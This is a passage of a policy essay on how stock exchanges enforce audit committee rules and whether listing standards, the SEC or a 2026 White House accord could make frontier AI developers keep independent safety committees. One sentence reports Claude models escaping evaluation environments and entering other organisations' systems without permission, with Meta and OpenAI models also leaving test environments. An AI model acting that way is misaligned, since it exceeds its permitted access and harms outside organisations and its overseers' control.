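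These proposals suit financial standards better than the audit committee rule. A company cannot raise its market value at will, so the threat of delisting may only add to its troubles. But nearly any company can find an independent director if it has several months and is willing to pay. Suppose a company worth $500 million would have to pay a new member $250,000 a year. If delisting cost its shareholders 19 percent, they would lose $95 million, so a board that cares at all about the share price will fill the seat.

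This is the best defence of combining a severe penalty with a long cure period. Shareholders lose nothing as long as the company responds to the threat, and the cure period gives a company that broke the rule through bad luck enough time to respond. A low number of delistings for audit committee breaches would then be a sign that the rule works, although the number would also be low if the exchange never enforced the rule.

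The defence fails if the people who control the company do not mind losing the listing. A controlling shareholder might welcome a lower share price before buying out the other investors. A company can leave Nasdaq voluntarily by giving ten days' notice before filing Form 25, as long as it discloses any listing standard it is failing. Gelter and Thel think lawsuits under state corporate law protect investors reasonably well in buyouts, but those suits concern the price and fairness of the deal, not whether the company has an independent audit committee.

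The threat of delisting must also be believable. An exchange that delists a large company loses the company's fees and harms thousands of investors, and everyone involved knows this. The exchanges have ruled out reprimands for federal breaches, which removes the easiest alternative to delisting. Nasdaq's panels and Council can still grant exceptions that put off the decision, at least for a year.

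This problem would be worse for a frontier AI developer. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it joined Nasdaq. At that valuation, a 5 percent fall would cost shareholders $75 billion, so an exchange would be under enormous pressure to give the developer more time. If it did delist a developer for having no independent safety committee, the developer could go on training and releasing models, so shareholders would lose money and the public would be no safer.

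## How exchanges enforce in practice and who supervises them

### What the counts show

There is no good public count of how often exchanges send companies notices about their audit committees, how often the companies then cure the breach, or how often they lose their listing. Companies must report each notice on Form 8-K, but someone would have to read the forms one by one to count them. *Delisting Notices* (2025) describes a summary of recent forms by the analyst Olga Usvyatsky, which puts share price and market value first among the common reasons for a notice. The exchanges' lists show only companies that are currently non-compliant, so a company drops off once it fills its empty audit committee seat.

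The most complete figures on exchange enforcement are old and cover standards other than those for audit committees. For its report *Securities Markets* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected data from the three largest markets on companies that fell below a numerical standard at any time in 2003.

| Market | Companies below a numerical standard in 2003 | Back in compliance at year end | Still below | Delisted |
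|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Stock Exchange (Amex) | 94 | 22 (23%) | 32 (34%) | 40 (43%) |
| Nasdaq | 617 | 381 (62%) | 45 (7%) | 191 (31%) |
| NYSE | 68 | 13 (19%) | 15 (22%) | 40 (59%) |

About a third of these 779 companies had lost their listing by the end of the year, so the exchanges do delist small and failing companies. But the figures are a poor guide to audit committee violations, because 486 of Nasdaq's 617 companies had a problem with their share price, and many of them recovered in a year when the whole market rose. A rising market doesn't fill an empty committee seat, but a company can usually find a director, so its chances of regaining compliance ought to be better.

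Amex also gave GAO a count that included governance and other non-numerical standards, which was 104 companies, only ten more than the count for numerical standards alone. If Amex compiled the two counts in the same way, few companies were counted for governance problems alone. That could mean companies complied, or that Amex rarely noticed when they did not.

Even a complete count of delistings would be hard to interpret, because a company that cannot keep its audit committee together often has other problems, and the committee may be only one of several reasons for delisting it. For example, the toothbrush maker Brüush Oral Care had a year-long cure period that ended in April 2024. According to Moomoo's *Bruush Oral Care Receives Additional Delisting Threat Over Audit*, the vacancy on its audit committee went to a Nasdaq hearings panel that was already due to consider the company's other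 deficiencies.

### What the exchanges check

The evidence on how the exchanges look for breaches is better. Cooley's *Warning*, a law firm's note to clients, describes a company that reported an audit committee member's resignation on Form 8-K without explaining how it would fill the seat. Nasdaq called to ask. Cooley concluded that Nasdaq was reading these forms for possible violations and sending deficiency letters without advance notice.

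Officials of all three markets told GAO in 2004 that they read proxy statements and other filings by hand, used automated systems to flag possible governance problems, and followed the financial press. Nasdaq compared the financial disclosures in proxy statements with the list of directors a company called independent. The exchanges relied on the company's own certification for matters that leave no public record, such as whether independent directors met without management. They said they could not verify such matters without being in the boardroom.

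The SEC's inspectors made the same distinction, telling GAO that an exchange could use public filings to determine whether audit committee members met the independence tests, but not whether the committee was actually overseeing the auditor. They suggested that exchanges read the agendas and minutes of a sample of companies, because reading every company's would be impractical.

The exchanges can therefore enforce the form of the committee. The enforcement figures don't measure the quality of the committees' work, so they are not evidence that Rule 10A-3 improved audits or reduced fraud.

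### Customers and competitors

An exchange charges a company a fee when it first lists, every year after that, and when it lists more shares. All three fees appear in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Accelerated Approval to a Proposed Rule Change* (2002), which approved changes to Amex's fees. When a company is delisted, the exchange loses these fees and some of the trading that the listing brought.

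The conflict predates for-profit exchanges. In early 2003, when member brokers still owned the NYSE, its chairman and other senior executives sat on the boards of business corporations. They agreed to give up those seats after a committee of the exchange's board recommended a ban. Later that year, while the NYSE was asking its listed companies to let independent directors set executives' pay, it disclosed that its own chairman's pay package was worth $139.5 million. He resigned in the controversy that followed.

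Both large exchanges now belong to shareholders. The NYSE became part of a public company in 2006, and Intercontinental Exchange, which runs several other markets, has owned it since 2013. Nasdaq's parent lists its shares on Nasdaq. Seeking profit gives managers a stronger reason to keep customers, but also a reason to protect investors' trust in the listing. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the company in breach. An exchange loses little by delisting a failing company, but if it delisted a famous one, it would lose fees, trading and prestige, and a rival would normally be glad to list the company.

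Some of the best evidence that competition weakens enforcement comes from how Nasdaq and the NYSE warned investors about noncompliant companies. From 1982 Nasdaq added a letter to the ticker symbols of some small companies that had fallen below its standards. It did not do this for the larger companies on its National Market because, its officials told GAO, the marker would have put that market at a disadvantage against the NYSE, which did not identify such companies until 2003. Neither exchange wanted to go first, so investors in larger companies went without a warning for about twenty years.

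When the NYSE introduced an indicator, it included it in its price data and let the firms that resell the data decide whether to display it. Five of the firms GAO contacted had no plans to do so. SEC inspectors suggested that the NYSE could use its contracts with the firms to require them to display it. NYSE officials called this impractical, partly because the data firms were also the exchange's customers.

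Nasdaq also relaxed its standards when many of its companies were failing them. After the attacks of September 2001, it suspended its minimum share price and one of its market value standards for three months, which helped at least 509 companies, about 11 percent of those it listed. Nasdaq argued that delisting them would push their investors into less regulated markets. That was a fair argument in a crisis, but Nasdaq then extended the time that smaller companies could stay below the minimum price from 90 days to as much as two years, and the SEC allowed each change. The SEC received no public comments on the last change, which it approved in December 2003 while warning that suspending a standard for too long could compromise investor protection.

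There is also substantial evidence that exchanges adopt strict rules despite competing for listings. In 2003 the NYSE introduced a yearly certification by chief executives that Nasdaq and Amex thought unnecessary, so fear of losing companies did not stop it from requiring more than its rivals. All three markets extended the duty to report audit committee breaches to their other governance standards, although the SEC had not required this. In 2026 Nasdaq made it easier to remove very small companies, even though it loses the fees of those it removes.

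Public reprimand letters don't fully fit either explanation. Amex and the NYSE adopted them in late 2003. Nasdaq officials told GAO that they opposed such letters because companies might knowingly break a rule if a letter was the only consequence. But Nasdaq proposed its own letters in 2005, and besides the reasons it gave, it may also have wanted to match its rivals.

### The Texas Stock Exchange

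The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE) in Dallas, a new competitor to the NYSE and Nasdaq, won SEC approval in 2025 and, according to Clifford Chance's *The Texas Stock Exchange* (2026), began trading on 10 July 2026. Revell's *Y'all Street launches* (2026) lists BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Charles Schwab among its backers. The older exchanges reacted before TXSE opened. The NYSE decided to move its Chicago exchange to Dallas and rename it NYSE Texas, and Nasdaq announced a regional headquarters, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas stock exchange gets federal approval* (2025).

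Companies have already switched to the Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE). WBAP's *Texas Stock Exchange Lands Nearly $100B In First Corporate Listings* (2026) reports that the pipeline company Energy Transfer and three affiliates left the NYSE for TXSE in October. WBAP's *Two Texas Companies Leave Nasdaq For Dallas-Based TXSE* (2026) reports that CECO Environmental and International Bancshares left Nasdaq later that month. A company's threat to leave is therefore more credible than it was when the NYSE and Nasdaq were the only serious choices.

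On 30 November TXSE asked the SEC to approve a set of changes that tighten some standards and loosen others. Alois (2026), in *Texas Stock Exchange Asks SEC For Changes In Listing Standards*, lists the numerical ones:

- a minimum price of $8 a share in an IPO, double the minimum at the NYSE and Nasdaq
- at least $40 million of new money raised in the offering
- 600 shareholders, compared with 400 at the NYSE
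- a minimum price of $2 for staying listed, also double the older exchanges' figure
- automatic delisting at $0.25, with no cure period.

TXSE would also let a company create a second class of shares with extra votes after it has listed, while the NYSE and Nasdaq allow this structure only if the company has it at its IPO. Traders Magazine's *Texas Stock Exchange Files Proposed Rules to Raise IPO Standards* (2026) adds that TXSE wants to ease the requirement for a shareholder vote on certain acquisitions. Advisor Perspectives' *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026) describes both changes as an effort to compete with the two older exchanges.

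Managers decide where a company lists, often with a controlling shareholder, and this helps explain the proposals. An $8 minimum price is no burden to a large company, and it keeps out the tiny ones that could embarrass the exchange. Rules on voting rights and acquisitions limit what the managers themselves can do, and these are the rules TXSE would relax. This fits the mission the exchange stated when it won approval, which Dallas Innovates' *SEC Greenlights Texas Stock Exchange* gives as reducing the burden of being public "while maintaining quantitative standards". An exchange can thus raise some standards while lowering others, which debates about whether competition leads to a race to the top or to the bottom tend to miss.

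It is too early to say how far TXSE will get. The SEC has yet to rule on the November proposals. TXSE withdrew another proposal on 3 December, according to the current title of the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 13.003* (2026). It had promoted that proposal, a change to proxy voting, as a remedy for shares that go unvoted when small investors do not respond.

### What the federal floor prevents

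The voting rights proposal shows what can happen when no federal rule sets a minimum governance standard. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's attempt to impose a common rule on shareholder votes. The SEC then persuaded the main exchanges to adopt similar policies, which lasted for three decades. But a voluntary policy binds only the exchanges that accept it, and a new exchange can ask to operate without it.

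TXSE cannot make the same offer on audit committees. Rule 10A-3 applies to every national exchange, so Energy Transfer still needed an independent audit committee after it moved from the NYSE to TXSE. The SEC could not lawfully approve a TXSE rule that dropped the requirement. The law firm Troutman compared the rulebooks and found TXSE's corporate governance rules strongly similar to Nasdaq's.

Exchanges can still compete on the standards they have added to Rule 10A-3's minimum requirements, as the NYSE is doing with its internal audit proposal. They can also compete on enforcement, by adopting the required text and then checking compliance lightly or granting extra time freely. Companies would notice the lighter enforcement, but investors probably would not. Only the SEC can prevent this, because no one else can inspect every exchange's records.

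### The SEC's powers over an exchange

Section 19(g) of the Exchange Act requires an exchange to comply with the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules. The exchange must also enforce them on its members, unless it has a reasonable justification for not doing so. Members are brokers, so the enforcement duty does not expressly cover listed companies. But an exchange that knowingly keeps listing a company with a defective audit committee still violates section 19(g), because the exchange itself is disobeying Rule 10A-3 and its own listing rules.

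Under Section 19(h), the SEC can, after notice and a hearing, censure an exchange, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. It can also remove or censure an officer or director who wilfully broke the rules or failed without justification to enforce them. The heavier penalties are barely usable against a large exchange because, like delisting, they harm innocent parties, but on a much larger scale. Suspending the NYSE would close the main market for thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong.

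In practice the SEC has used censures, fines and promises of reform to discipline market operators for poor oversight of trading. In 1996 it censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran Nasdaq, for failing to properly investigate anticompetitive conduct among Nasdaq's dealers. In 1999 it found that the NYSE had put too few resources into examining its floor brokers. Both organisations agreed to maintain a substantial, independent internal review staff.

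The SEC first fined an exchange for poor regulatory oversight in 2013, when the Chicago Board Options Exchange paid $6 million. The exchange had failed to enforce short-selling rules against a member firm, and its staff had helped the firm answer the SEC's investigators. None of these cases concerned audit committees, and the SEC has apparently never penalized an exchange for tolerating a bad audit committee.

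The SEC more often uses inspections. Its staff visit an exchange, examine how it runs its listing programme and send it a report with recommendations. The reports are not public, so outsiders learn about them mainly when others, such as GAO, write about them. By 2003 the inspectors were fairly satisfied with the two largest markets, finding that Nasdaq's listing staff followed its procedures and that the NYSE had substantially improved since a 1998 inspection.

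However, SEC officials told GAO that, as far as they knew, they had never asked for an exchange's internal audit reports when inspecting a listing programme. They feared that exchange employees would be less frank with internal reviewers if the reports went to the government. GAO pointed out that other federal inspectors routinely asked for such reports, and that the exchanges' reports covered the same subjects as the SEC's inspections.

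### The American Stock Exchange

The best-documented failure was at Amex, then the third-largest market. In September 2000 a press report questioned the quality of the companies it was admitting. Representative John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversaw the SEC, asked GAO to investigate, and GAO published its findings in *Securities Regulation* (2001).

Amex called its numerical requirements "guidelines" and kept the discretion to list companies that missed them. SEC inspectors found that it was increasingly using this discretion. About 9 percent of the companies it listed between January 1998 and August 1999 fell short of the guidelines, and about 22 percent of those it listed over the next fourteen and a half months did. Investors had no easy way to tell which companies these were.

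Amex was also slow to remove companies. In July 2001, 71 of its 704 listed companies were below the guidelines for staying listed. Twenty had been below them for one to two years, and twelve for longer. The inspectors had criticised such delays in 1997, and Amex had agreed in response to review each case every quarter. It held the reviews, but the inspectors found in 2001 that it still was not delisting companies in time.

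The inspectors recommended mandatory standards and firm time limits and, until those were in place, a marker on the ticker symbols of companies that fell short. In 2001 Amex refused to give up its discretion or add the marker, arguing that companies deserved individual judgment. It also complained that the marker would make it look like the only exchange with weak companies, since neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq's National Market used one. The complaint was partly justified, though GAO noted that Nasdaq's market for small companies, Amex's closest competitor, did use a marker.

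Amex changed its mind and committed to mandatory standards only after seeing a draft of GAO's review. GAO reported in 2004 that Amex had adopted them, along with firm time limits. Nearly five years passed between the first inspectors' report and the new rules, although the SEC's commissioners could have ordered the changes at any point. Amex seems to have responded more to the prospect of criticism in a public report to Congress than to the SEC's legal powers.

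The Amex case concerned numerical guidelines, and Rule 10A-3 prevents part of what went wrong there. An exchange cannot admit a company whose audit committee fails the federal tests unless the rule's own exemptions or phase-ins apply. But an exchange still decides how long most cure periods last and how many exceptions follow them, and the Amex case shows that it can follow every procedure it promised and still let a breach continue for years. This evidence is over twenty years old. Better systems and the Form 8-K requirement have since made breaches more visible, but no comparable recent review is publicly available to confirm that enforcement has improved.

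### Chinese companies and the threat of a trading ban

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 is a rare test of whether large, healthy companies respond to the threat of losing their American listing. Sarbanes-Oxley had also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit public companies. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities denied the board full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, but American exchanges still listed those auditors' clients. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth roughly $300 million, and Congress passed the Act that December.

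The Act does not rely on the exchanges' judgment. The board decides whether a foreign country's authorities are preventing it from inspecting auditors there. The SEC then identifies each company that used such an auditor for its annual report. If a company is identified for two consecutive years (three before Congress shortened the period in December 2022), the SEC must ban trading in its shares. The ban covers over-the-counter markets as well as exchanges, so the company cannot move its shares over the counter, as delisted companies usually do.

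In December 2021 the board determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 250 Chinese companies had American listings at the time, including Alibaba, and most faced a ban by 2024. In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview the auditors' staff. More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. In December the board declared that it had full access for the first time and withdrew its 2021 determination.

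The threat had achieved in under two years what a decade of negotiation had not. It was believable because it had a date, it applied to every exchange, and no official could grant a company more time because of its size. The Chinese government also had its own reasons to settle, since its economy was weak and its technology companies wanted foreign capital. The companies could lobby for access, but only Beijing could grant it, whereas a company in breach of Rule 10A-3 can cure the breach itself.

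Five state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and China Life, left instead, announcing two weeks before the agreement that they would delist from the NYSE. They had listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai and little American trading, so they lost little by leaving. Any listing condition has this weakness when a controlling shareholder can list the company elsewhere.

Through 2025 the board had not renewed its determination against China, and the SEC had not banned any company's shares under the Act. The board can make a new determination whenever China obstructs it, which would start a new two-year period. Pressure for removal has since shifted to issues that audit inspections cannot settle. In May 2025 two Republican committee chairmen in Congress asked the SEC to delist Alibaba and other Chinese companies over alleged ties to the Chinese military.

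The first inspections also showed that access to audit papers did not guarantee good audits. In May 2023 the board reported on eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PwC's in Hong Kong. In all four of KPMG's and three of PwC's, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This does not prove that the accounts were wrong, and the board said it expected high rates in a first inspection. But Chinese companies listed in New York were already subject to Rule 10A-3, with audit committees responsible for overseeing these auditors, and the problem was found only when inspectors read the audit papers.

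## What a substitute enforcer for AI developers would need

Exchanges enforce the audit committee rule least effectively when the company is very large, when the people who control it don't mind leaving the exchange, or when the problem is how the committee behaves. Any enforcer of safety committee requirements at frontier developers would face the same difficulties.

### Kraakman's conditions

The best-known theory of gatekeepers comes from the law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. He studied laws that penalize third parties for helping a wrongdoer when they could have refused. An accountant who will not certify false accounts, for example, can stop a share offering without having any power to fine or arrest anyone. Kraakman argued that such laws are likely to work under four conditions:

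- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a government can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- Third parties do not already have enough private reason to refuse their help.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

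Ordinary penalties are arguably too weak for frontier developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company would take in enough revenue to cover a $10 million fine in less than an hour and a half. A legislature could set much larger fines, but a developer whose model caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for the damage. Private incentives help only partly, because investors don't want a disaster but also profit when their developer releases a model before its rivals do.

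Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out of a market, from chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. An exchange is mainly a bouncer, because it examines a company closely before admitting it and afterwards relies on public filings and the company's own reports. This limited monitoring is tolerable for audit committees because the outside auditor already works inside the company and sees its records. AI developers have no established equivalent of that auditor, so a bouncer for them would have less information.

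### Six questions for any candidate

Kraakman's conditions and the exchanges' record together suggest six questions to ask about a possible enforcer:

1. Does the developer need what the gatekeeper controls?
2. Can the developer get it somewhere else?
3. Can the gatekeeper see a breach?
4. Does the gatekeeper have a reason to act on one?
5. Are there lesser penalties before the final one, with notice and a right of appeal?
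6. Does someone supervise the gatekeeper?

Kraakman's account covers need, alternatives, detection and motive. The exchanges' history shows that penalties and supervision matter too. Nasdaq cannot even reprimand a company for breaching a federal audit committee standard, so its only real sanction is delisting, which it would hesitate to use on a large company. The American Stock Exchange let weak companies keep their listings for years and changed course only after the Government Accountability Office reviewed it for Congress.

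The questions don't deserve equal weight. Congress can order companies to report breaches, create an appeals process, appoint a supervisor and penalize a gatekeeper that does nothing. It has much less control over whether a developer needs what a gatekeeper provides and whether the developer can get it elsewhere, so a candidate that fails on those two points is hard to fix.

### How large the threat must be

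A developer that weighs costs and benefits will comply if the chance of losing access, multiplied by the value of that access, is greater than the cost of complying:

*p* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that the gatekeeper will cut it off if it keeps refusing. *V* is what access is worth to the people making the decision, and *C* is what compliance would cost them.

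Suppose a listed developer is worth $1 trillion and expects a serious safety committee to delay one major release by a few weeks, at a cost of $2 billion. Delisting would reduce the company's value by 4 percent, or $40 billion. The developer will therefore comply if it puts the chance of delisting above 5 percent. The table compares delisting with a milder and a harsher penalty. All the numbers are invented.

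| Penalty | Value at stake (*V*) | Chance the developer expects (*p*) | Expected loss | Does it exceed the $2 billion cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new shares listed for six months | $6 billion | 60% | $3.6 billion | Yes |
| Delisting | $40 billion | 4% | $1.6 billion | No |
| Ban on all trading in the shares | $400 billion | 0.2% | $0.8 billion | No |

The trading ban would do the most damage but deter the developer least, because it would hurt pension funds and millions of small investors, and the developer doubts that any official would accept the blame. The ban puts about 67 times as much value at stake as the mildest penalty, but the developer thinks it is 300 times less likely.

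A severe threat can be credible. Chinese companies and their government took the 2020 threat of a trading ban seriously, largely because the law set a date and left officials little discretion. Congress could write a safety committee mandate the same way. But the companies at risk then were foreign, and Congress would find it harder to let a ban take effect on one of the most valuable companies in the United States when it could repeal the deadline instead.

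The condition also helps explain why companies so often comply only in form. A committee that meets, takes minutes and never objects costs little more than its members' pay, while one that sometimes stops a release could cost billions. Even a weak threat is therefore enough to make a developer set up the first kind, and if the gatekeeper can't tell the two apart, doing so removes the threat.

The burden of complying depends largely on what competitors have to do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did. He also interprets its filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own AI research. A developer with that view will consider a delay much more harmful if it alone has to wait than if every rival has a committee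 with the same powers. A mandate that leaves out one strong competitor therefore makes compliance more burdensome for all the others.

### The developers on Nasdaq

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It is a controlled company but still needs an independent audit committee. If it uses the phase-in, it has until about mid-June 2027 to make every member independent.

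Anthropic joined Nasdaq five months later. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company applied to list on the Nasdaq Global Select Market, the exchange's top tier, and described itself as a controlled company. Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits.

However, the Class F share carries no vote on most board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes most of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

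Directors chosen in this way would suit a safety committee because neither management nor the ordinary shareholders chose them. If Congress copied Rule 10A-3's tests, such a director could qualify as long as she took no fees from the company and was not an affiliate herself. The trust's choice of her would not disqualify her, even if the trust counted as controlling Anthropic, because the SEC dropped its plan to disqualify anyone an affiliate had designated. But independence would not make her an expert, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body.

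The same tests would miss some conflicts of interest. Anthropic's Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, carry no votes unless the law requires them. Rule 10A-3's 10 percent safe harbour counts only voting shares. An executive of a partner with a very large Class N stake could therefore come within the safe harbour and sit on the committee.

The separation of votes from money also affects the deterrence condition. A delisting costs shareholders in proportion to what they own, but a controlling group decides based on its own losses, so *V* should measure that group's loss rather than the company's. Anthropic's founders would lose nothing on the Class F share itself, whatever happened to the market price, though they would lose on any ordinary shares they own.

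### OpenAI and others outside the exchanges

Most of the leading American AI developers are now listed, including SpaceX, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta and Alphabet have been on Nasdaq for years. The main exception is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 September that it would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

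That fundraising is strong evidence that a frontier developer can do without an exchange, at least for a while. Few companies have raised $30 billion in a public offering. If private investors will supply that much, a developer that dislikes a listing condition can put off listing for years. Altman's reason for waiting also complicates the case for using exchanges. He suggested that a company may find it easier to make careful decisions before it has public shareholders, but a safety committee mandate that began at listing would not apply during that period.

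Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no American listing either. Alibaba has one, but it is also listed in Hong Kong. A rule covering American exchanges would give foreign developers another reason to raise money at home, as PetroChina and China Life did when they left the NYSE in 2022.

### What Rule 10A-3 covers at these companies

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has to let its audit committee review an AI model, because the committee's duties under Rule 10A-3 concern only the company's accounts and their audit. An engineer at xAI who thinks a model is dangerous has no right under the rule to take that concern to the committee unless it also affects the accounts. The NYSE requires audit committees to discuss how the company manages risk in general, but these developers are on Nasdaq, which does not.

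Securities law requires a listed developer to tell investors about serious risks. Basu cites a Reuters report that a leaked version of Anthropic's prospectus contained a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that accurately discloses such a risk has complied with the disclosure rules, even if it then releases the model. Disclosure helps investors decide whether to buy the shares, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not investors.

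### Could an exchange enforce a safety committee?

Congress would have to require the standard, because an exchange that adopted one on its own would probably lose in court. Congress could copy section 301 and direct the SEC to make exchanges refuse to list any frontier developer without an independent safety committee. Much of the existing enforcement process would carry over, including Form 8-K notices, hearings and SEC review.

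An exchange would have the most power just before an IPO, when early investors and employees are waiting to sell their shares. Once the company has its money, the exchange has less to withhold. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand when it filed. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to spend billions of dollars more than it brought in during its first years as a public company. Mowshowitz is more optimistic and points out that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Either way, with commitments of that size, Anthropic will probably raise more money from investors, which is much easier for a listed company.

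It would be simple to check that the committee exists, but harder to check that it has authority over deployment. Congress could let the exchange check part of that authority from documents as well, by requiring the committee to approve each major release in writing and the developer to send the exchange the signed approval before the release date. An exchange employee with no knowledge of AI could then check that the approval came before the release.

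The exchange still could not judge whether the committee had understood the model, and it would learn nothing about models that a developer uses only internally. The second gap is serious because some of the worst recent incidents happened before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. A committee that only approved releases would have had no say in any of these tests. Its authority would need to start earlier, but an exchange cannot see when a developer begins to train or test a model.

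Nasdaq also has little commercial reason to be strict. It would be enforcing the rule against Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic at once, which are among the listings it would least like to lose. The NYSE and the Texas Stock Exchange would have to apply the same rule, but they could tell companies they would be more patient. A specific duty to act by a fixed date, overseen by the SEC, would help more than Nasdaq's concern for its reputation.

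The penalties would also need to change. Delisting Alphabet because its safety committee had a conflicted member would punish the owners of a business that earns most of its money from advertising, and delisting SpaceX would hurt people who invested in rockets and satellites. A more credible penalty would be for the exchange to refuse to list the developer's new shares until it complied. Existing shareholders could keep trading, but the company would find it harder to raise money, buy other firms or pay its staff in shares, all of which managers care about. The restriction would need careful drafting so that it did not cancel shares already promised to employees.

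The SEC could supervise such a scheme with its present powers over exchanges, and it knows how to check whether Nasdaq reads filings and sends notices on time. But its expertise is in securities, and nobody in Congress, the SEC or Nasdaq would know much about AI models. Listing standards could therefore produce properly constituted safety committees at most of the large American developers, but with little assurance that the committees worked. The standards would not apply to OpenAI while it stays private.

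### The White House accord

The leading developers have already promised to have independent committees. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers of safety controls:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use
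- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three, receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

This closely resembles the system for company accounts, with its internal controls, internal audit, outside auditor and audit committee, except in enforcement. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep a self-regulatory framework for the big developers.

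The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines they agreed to.

| Deadline | What each company said it would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
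| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The commitment on the board committee is the weakest of the five. In the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to hire the auditor but only "will aim to" have the committee meet. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor in December, receive no report for a year and still have kept its promise.

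The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also leave out most of what gives an audit committee its strength. They include no test of independence, so each company can decide who counts as independent. They do not give the committee the power to choose the outside auditor or hire its own advisers. If management picks the auditor and sets its fee, the arrangement has the flaw the SEC identified at McKesson & Robbins in 1940. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but it has no stated power to hold back a model until the company does.

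A company that breaks its promise has no access to lose, so *p* in the deterrence condition is zero and only other motives remain for keeping the promise. The companies want to stay on good terms with the administration, and none of them wants to be the only one without an auditor in January. A company that falsely told investors it had the committee could also face a securities fraud case. But openly missing the January date would break no law.

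The accord also mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, which gives the companies a reason to show that voluntary measures work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility for safety (both in Basu). The history of audit committees partly supports each view. Many companies formed one before any exchange required it, but Congress still decided in 2002 that it had to define independence in law.

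### Committees that already have an enforcer

Calls for board-level oversight of AI safety are older than the accord. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, reports a survey of experts on 50 practices for leading developers, including a permanent board committee on risk. The survey measured support for the practices but did not propose an enforcer.

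The European Union has gone further. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has developers that sign it assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, which they can do by giving the job to a board committee. The code is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission enforces the Act and can restrict a model's access to the large EU market or, as a lesser penalty, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. However, the code does not require that such a committee be able to veto releases.

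A safety committee with such a veto exists at OpenAI, the developer that exchanges cannot reach. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose the plan. They agreed in October 2025, on conditions that included giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the power to require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

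Unlike an exchange, the attorneys general could withhold an agreement that OpenAI badly wanted and could not get elsewhere, so they got their conditions without a new statute. But OpenAI needed that agreement only once, and the attorneys general have since had to rely on monitoring and the threat of a lawsuit. They also have no comparable hold over a developer that was never a charity.

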